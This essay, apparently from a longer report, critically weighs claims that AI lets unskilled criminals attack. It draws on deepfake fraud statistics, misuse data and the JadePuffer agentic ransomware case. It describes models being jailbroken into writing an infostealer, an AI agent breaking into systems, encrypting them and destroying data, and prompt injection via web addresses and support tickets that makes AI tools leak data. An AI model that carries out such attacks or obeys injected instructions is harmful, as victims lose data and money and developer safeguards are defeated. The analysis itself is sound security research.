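Very little of this money can have come from deepfaked KYC checks. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams made up $632 million of it, which leaves about $261 million for all other AI-assisted fraud. The FBI warned that its count might be too low. Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, and a bank that never discovers a fake customer won't file a complaint.

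Police and regulators don't seem to publish regular counts of deepfakes in identity checks, so trend figures come mostly from companies that sell protection against them. One such vendor, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, reports a fairly modest share in *One in every 100 identity check failures involves a deepfake document* (2026). The figure covers faked documents, images and videos, but only those that someone caught.

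Entrust, another vendor, saw its deepfake detections rise 165% in a year, according to CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026). Better detection would raise that number even if criminals used no more deepfakes than before. CyberSec24 also notes that some fraudsters replay genuine photos or videos stolen from the person they are impersonating, which requires no deepfake.

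The most dramatic figure comes from Shufti, another vendor of identity checks, whose *Deepfake Identity Fraud Index Report 2026* (2026) projects that deepfake fraud will rise 495% in 2026, to almost six times its 2025 level. Shufti's forecast of forged documents assumes that the rates from January to May will hold all year, according to Biometric Update's *Shufti forecasts 39X more deepfake ID documents attacks this year*. A few large campaigns in those months could therefore have inflated the document forecast.

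AI-made documents account for nearly all of the projected rise. They made up 11.9% of the deepfake fraud Shufti counted in 2025, but the company expects them to increase about fortyfold, according to Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026). For every 100 cases in 2025, that would mean about 475 document cases in 2026, up from 12, while all other cases would rise from 88 to about 120. Live video deepfakes and face swaps would hardly increase. If Shufti is even roughly right, 2026 will bring much more growth in the cheap forged documents that Maor demonstrated with ChatGPT than in the face videos that made ProKYC seem new.

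## Attackers without technical skill, 2025–2026

In 2024 Maor still described criminal use of AI as nascent. A year later he was arguing that AI had created a new kind of attacker, which Cato CTRL calls the "zero-knowledge threat actor": someone who relies on AI in place of technical skill. (The term has nothing to do with zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography.)

Maor's SecurityWeek column *AI Giving Rise of the ‘Zero-Knowledge’ Threat Actor* appeared after March 18, 2025, when Cato published the research it relies on. He wrote that cybercrime pays well, but that only people with deep knowledge of programming, networks and other technical fields had been able to write malware, find weaknesses and get past defenses. He argued that AI now supplies that knowledge, and that its guardrails don't reliably stop people who ask for help with a crime. He concluded that low-skilled attackers would "grow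 exponentially" in number and ability.

The first step of this argument is too strong. Unskilled people were committing cybercrimes long before ChatGPT, and the security industry calls those who run other people's tools "script kiddies." As DFRLab noted in 2023, a criminal who doesn't understand ransomware can buy it. AI therefore makes a difference only if it brings in many more unskilled attackers or lets them do more than bought tools did.

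### Cato's malware test

Maor's main evidence was an experiment in which his colleague Vitaly Simonovich, who had never written malware, got four mainstream AI models to write a working infostealer (malware that steals passwords and other credentials). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researcher Proves GenAI Tools Can Develop Google Chrome Infostealers*, the models were ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Simonovich tested the infostealer on a browser he had filled with fake passwords. Cato reported the findings to the companies. Microsoft and OpenAI acknowledged the message but did nothing more, and DeepSeek never answered.

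The experiment is good evidence that guardrails were weak in early 2025, but much poorer evidence about novices, because only one person took part and nobody tried the same task without AI for comparison. It also did not include a real attack, in which a criminal with a working infostealer still has to get it onto someone's computer, keep security software from noticing it and find a use for the passwords.

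Simonovich was also experienced. The biography accompanying Maor, Cherny and Simonovich (2026), in *Highlights from the 2026 Cato CTRL™ Threat Report*, published a year later, lists more than nine years in cybersecurity, including time leading teams of analysts. A person with that background can tell whether a program works and what to ask for next, which is where DFRLab's beginners got stuck. Most people have "no malware coding experience," and that probably includes many security professionals.

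The four models are now out of date, and newer ones refuse more often. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests that the company designed itself, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### AI in real attacks

Maor also predicted in the column that in the "not-so-distant future," novices would be able to study a target, find its weaknesses, choose a way in and run a multi-stage attack. He expected AI bots to monitor their own progress and adapt to what they learned about the target.

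Anthropic's records of misuse offer some support for this. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

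Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, mainly malware, while only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network. But use was shifting toward live attacks, and Guru and colleagues saw more people of low and middling skill asking for help with them. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, which is about what one would expect if Maor were right that skill matters less than it did.

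The scores measure how worrying an account looked, though, and an account could score high without having harmed anyone. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyze, and those accounts may not be typical. The highest-scoring attacker was a group that broke into government and critical-infrastructure systems in several countries. It built its own software around Claude so that the model could carry out much of the work, which a beginner would be unlikely to do.

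The best examples of attackers closer to Maor's description are in Japan. Smashing Security's *JadePuffer*, a podcast episode from July 2026, covers the arrest of a 15-year-old accused of using ChatGPT to build a tool that canceled 46,812 accounts at an anime streaming service in under four hours. In December 2025, police had arrested a 17-year-old over another tool built with ChatGPT, which allegedly took 7.25 million records from a chain of internet cafes. The 15-year-old had been teaching himself about computers since primary school, so he already had some technical knowledge.

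The podcast's host, Graham Cluley, thought AI had noticeably narrowed the gap between a curious teenager and a capable attacker. His guest, Zoë Rose, wasn't so sure. She said script kiddies could already do such things with other tools, and perhaps AI was "just faster." She also pointed out that the teenagers got caught, so they apparently hadn't learned the skill of evading the police from ChatGPT.

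Companies that investigate break-ins mostly see AI speeding up familiar attacks. The first finding of Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's work for more than 625,000 customers, is that AI is "compressing attack timelines, not inventing new attack types." Sophos' best example is an attacker it caught in May 2026 using around a dozen AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using other software). The agents wrote malware and tested it against products from Sophos and its competitors, doing in days what would have taken a person weeks. The attacker later stole data and deployed ransomware.

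This attacker had set up a small software laboratory, with separate virtual machines for each security product, and a human reviewed the results. The attacker was already competent, and AI made the work faster. The AI agents recorded nearly complete success against the security products, but Sophos' analysts found that the evidence didn't fully support this.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat intelligence team, came to much the same view after hundreds of investigations. In the team's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, threat intelligence director Andy Piazza agrees with Maor that AI lowers the barrier to entry. But he had seen no meaningful change in what attackers could do, and thought media coverage made AI-assisted attacks look more common than they were.

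AI usually leaves no trace in an attack, so Sophos believes the true number of AI-assisted attacks is higher than any security company can prove. It could document its May case only because the attacker left the development files on a device that its analysts could examine. To an investigator, a novice who got competent code from a chatbot might look like any other competent attacker.

### JadePuffer

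The closest match to Maor's forecast of a bot that runs a whole attack is JadePuffer, which the security company Sysdig reported on July 1, 2026. Sysdig called it "the first documented case of agentic ransomware" (Paganini, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*). An AI agent broke into a server and collected passwords and other credentials. It then moved to a second system, where it encrypted a database and destroyed data, all "without a human at the keyboard."

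When the agent failed to create a hidden administrator account, it diagnosed and fixed the error in 31 seconds, according to Smashing Security. Cluley thought a person would have needed far longer just to look up the error message.

The agent then bungled the extortion. It generated a key for unlocking the victim's files but never sent it to the criminals, so paying wouldn't have brought the data back. The ransom note also gave an example bitcoin address copied from technical documentation, so the attackers would have earned nothing. They had also picked an easy victim, which had left software exposed to the internet for at least a year after a patch came out.

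JadePuffer had human help, although it is unclear how much. Sysdig's researchers later discussed "the direction of a threat actor" on *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an episode of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. Richard Emerson of Unit 42, apparently talking about the same case, said the agent ran the attack from end to end but was "not fully autonomous." It is also unclear how skilled the human was. An expert could have built the agent, or a beginner could have pointed an existing one at a target and missed the mistakes. JadePuffer is therefore better evidence for Maor's forecast about bots than for his forecast about novices.

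Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, reported a second JadePuffer campaign less than three weeks after the first, which used new ransomware built to destroy the files that make up AI models. Even so, Sophos considers fully autonomous attacks "unconfirmed at scale."

### Laboratory tests

AI models can do much more in a laboratory than criminals have so far done with them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in.

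AISI reported on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models broke into its Zero Energy cyber test the first time it tried them. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

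These results support Maor's central premise, that AI could supply the expertise an attacker lacks, far better than Cato's infostealer did. The models found a way through a hardened network without human help, so someone who could give such a model a target would need little skill.

Few criminals are in that position. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, and it warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in the public versions. No defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI's own specialists ran the tests, so nobody has yet measured how far a beginner would get.

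Open models could eventually let attackers get around safeguards, because the developer can't control what people do with a downloaded copy. In AISI's tests in 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. AISI has since found a smaller gap, but cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps in ability. If they do match them, Maor's forecast about novices could come true fairly quickly.

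### AI systems as targets

By March 2026 Maor was also looking at attacks on AI itself. The highlights of Cato's annual threat report, which he wrote with Inga Cherny and Simonovich, describe five discoveries from the previous year, including the WormGPT variants and the fake passport made with ChatGPT. Maor and his colleagues say these two confirm that attacks no longer require great skill, but neither discovery showed that much.

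Two other discoveries concern attacks on AI systems. HashJack hides instructions in a web address, where an AI assistant built into a browser may read and follow them. Maor and colleagues call it "the first known indirect prompt injection technique," but Maor had described one in 2024, when he wrote about instructions hidden in malware to fool an AI tool. In the other attack, an outsider could plant instructions in a support ticket to make an AI tool connected to Atlassian's software leak internal data.

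In the fifth discovery, Cato showed that Claude Skills, a feature for giving Claude reusable instructions and code, could help deploy a known type of ransomware. Maor and colleagues call this "a critical escalation" and write that AI is now helping attackers during an attack.

They write that Cato found a "decisive shift" in how threat actors behave, but four of the five discoveries were Cato's own demonstrations, and only the WormGPT variants came from criminals.

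Other evidence does show criminals targeting AI systems. Sophos lists an incident where attackers used access tokens stolen from a company's chatbot to get into the Salesforce data of that company's customers. JadePuffer's agent took its victim's keys for services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Unit 42, thieves use such keys to run AI at the victim's expense, and the bill can reach millions of dollars. Maor was right about this change, although criminals often target a company's AI just for its credentials.

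### The end of responsible disclosure

Maor returned to unskilled attackers later in 2026, in SecurityWeek's *The Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor and the End of Responsible Disclosure*. Under responsible disclosure, the usual way of handling a new software flaw, the researcher who finds it tells the software's maker privately. The maker confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a patch, and users get time to install it before anyone publishes the details. The system depends on attackers not finding the flaw in the meantime.

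Maor thinks AI is reducing the time that software makers and users have to react to flaws. He writes that criminals still want the same things, such as passwords and sensitive data, but AI helps them find and exploit flaws faster and lets more people take part. An attacker with little knowledge can plan more steps and test more options than before. Small companies are the natural first victims because they are slow to install patches and have few people watching for trouble. Many also supply larger companies, so attackers can use them to reach those companies.

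He is more careful here than in the first column. He writes that human judgment still matters for choosing targets, running the infrastructure behind an attack and turning access into damage. He says AI "has not made every attacker advanced" but has made low-skill attackers "far more capable." This claim is easier to defend than the one about exponential growth, and it fits the Japanese cases well.

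His evidence on disclosure is thinner. He cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which exploiting software flaws had become the most common way into victims' systems, at 31% of incidents. That figure doesn't measure how many attackers used AI or how many were unskilled. He gives no example of a novice finding a flaw that the software's maker didn't already know about.

There is better evidence that attackers are moving faster. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA set a three-day deadline for patching the most dangerous flaws, citing AI as one reason. Within days, according to Sophos, attackers had exploited a flaw in an Ivanti product less than 24 hours after someone published sample attack code.

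But that attack came after the flaw was public. It shows that users have less time to install a patch, but not whether makers have less time to write one before disclosure. Makers lose that time only if attackers independently find the same flaw before the patch is ready. AI makes that more likely, as AISI's tests suggest, and Maor may turn out to be right. For now, "the end" in his title overstates his argument, which is only that disclosure is under pressure. Many victims, like JadePuffer's, aren't affected either way because they haven't installed patches that already exist.

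### Maor's advice and what Cato sells

Maor gives companies the same advice in both columns. They should train employees to recognize AI-written phishing, test their own AI systems for jailbreaks, install patches quickly and rehearse their response to an attack. They should also follow established guidelines for AI security and replace separate security tools with a single system "like SASE."

Cato sells SASE (secure access service edge), which combines a company's networking and security in one cloud service. Both columns identify Maor as a Cato executive, but neither mentions that Cato would profit from this advice. He also wrote a February 2026 column in the trade publication SC Media about how SASE helps companies inspect encrypted traffic.

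Cato has a large financial stake in the subject. Its annual recurring revenue passed $415 million in July 2026, up 42% in a year (Globes, *Cato Networks annual recurring revenue exceeds $415m*, 2026). A week later, the company launched a SASE feature that predicts an attacker's likely path and blocks it, and it markets the feature as protection against AI-assisted attacks (Dubie, *Cato Networks launches agentic threat prevention*, 2026).

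The advice may still be sound, since a company with a dozen unconnected security tools may well miss an attack that a single system would catch. But Maor offers no evidence that SASE stops unskilled attackers better than the alternatives. Sophos and Palo Alto Networks take a calmer view of AI, but they also sell security products and benefit from telling customers that existing defenses still work.

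The rest of his advice costs less to follow and has better support. Installing patches promptly would have closed the hole that JadePuffer used. The 2026 threat report adds sensible precautions for companies that use AI agents, such as giving them access only to the data they need and having a person approve risky actions. Maor and colleagues also recommend keeping a list of every AI service that employees use, which may be harder than it sounds. The host of the TechSpective Podcast, introducing an interview with Maor on the subject, wrote that companies can't solve the problem by banning AI tools, because people find a way around the ban.
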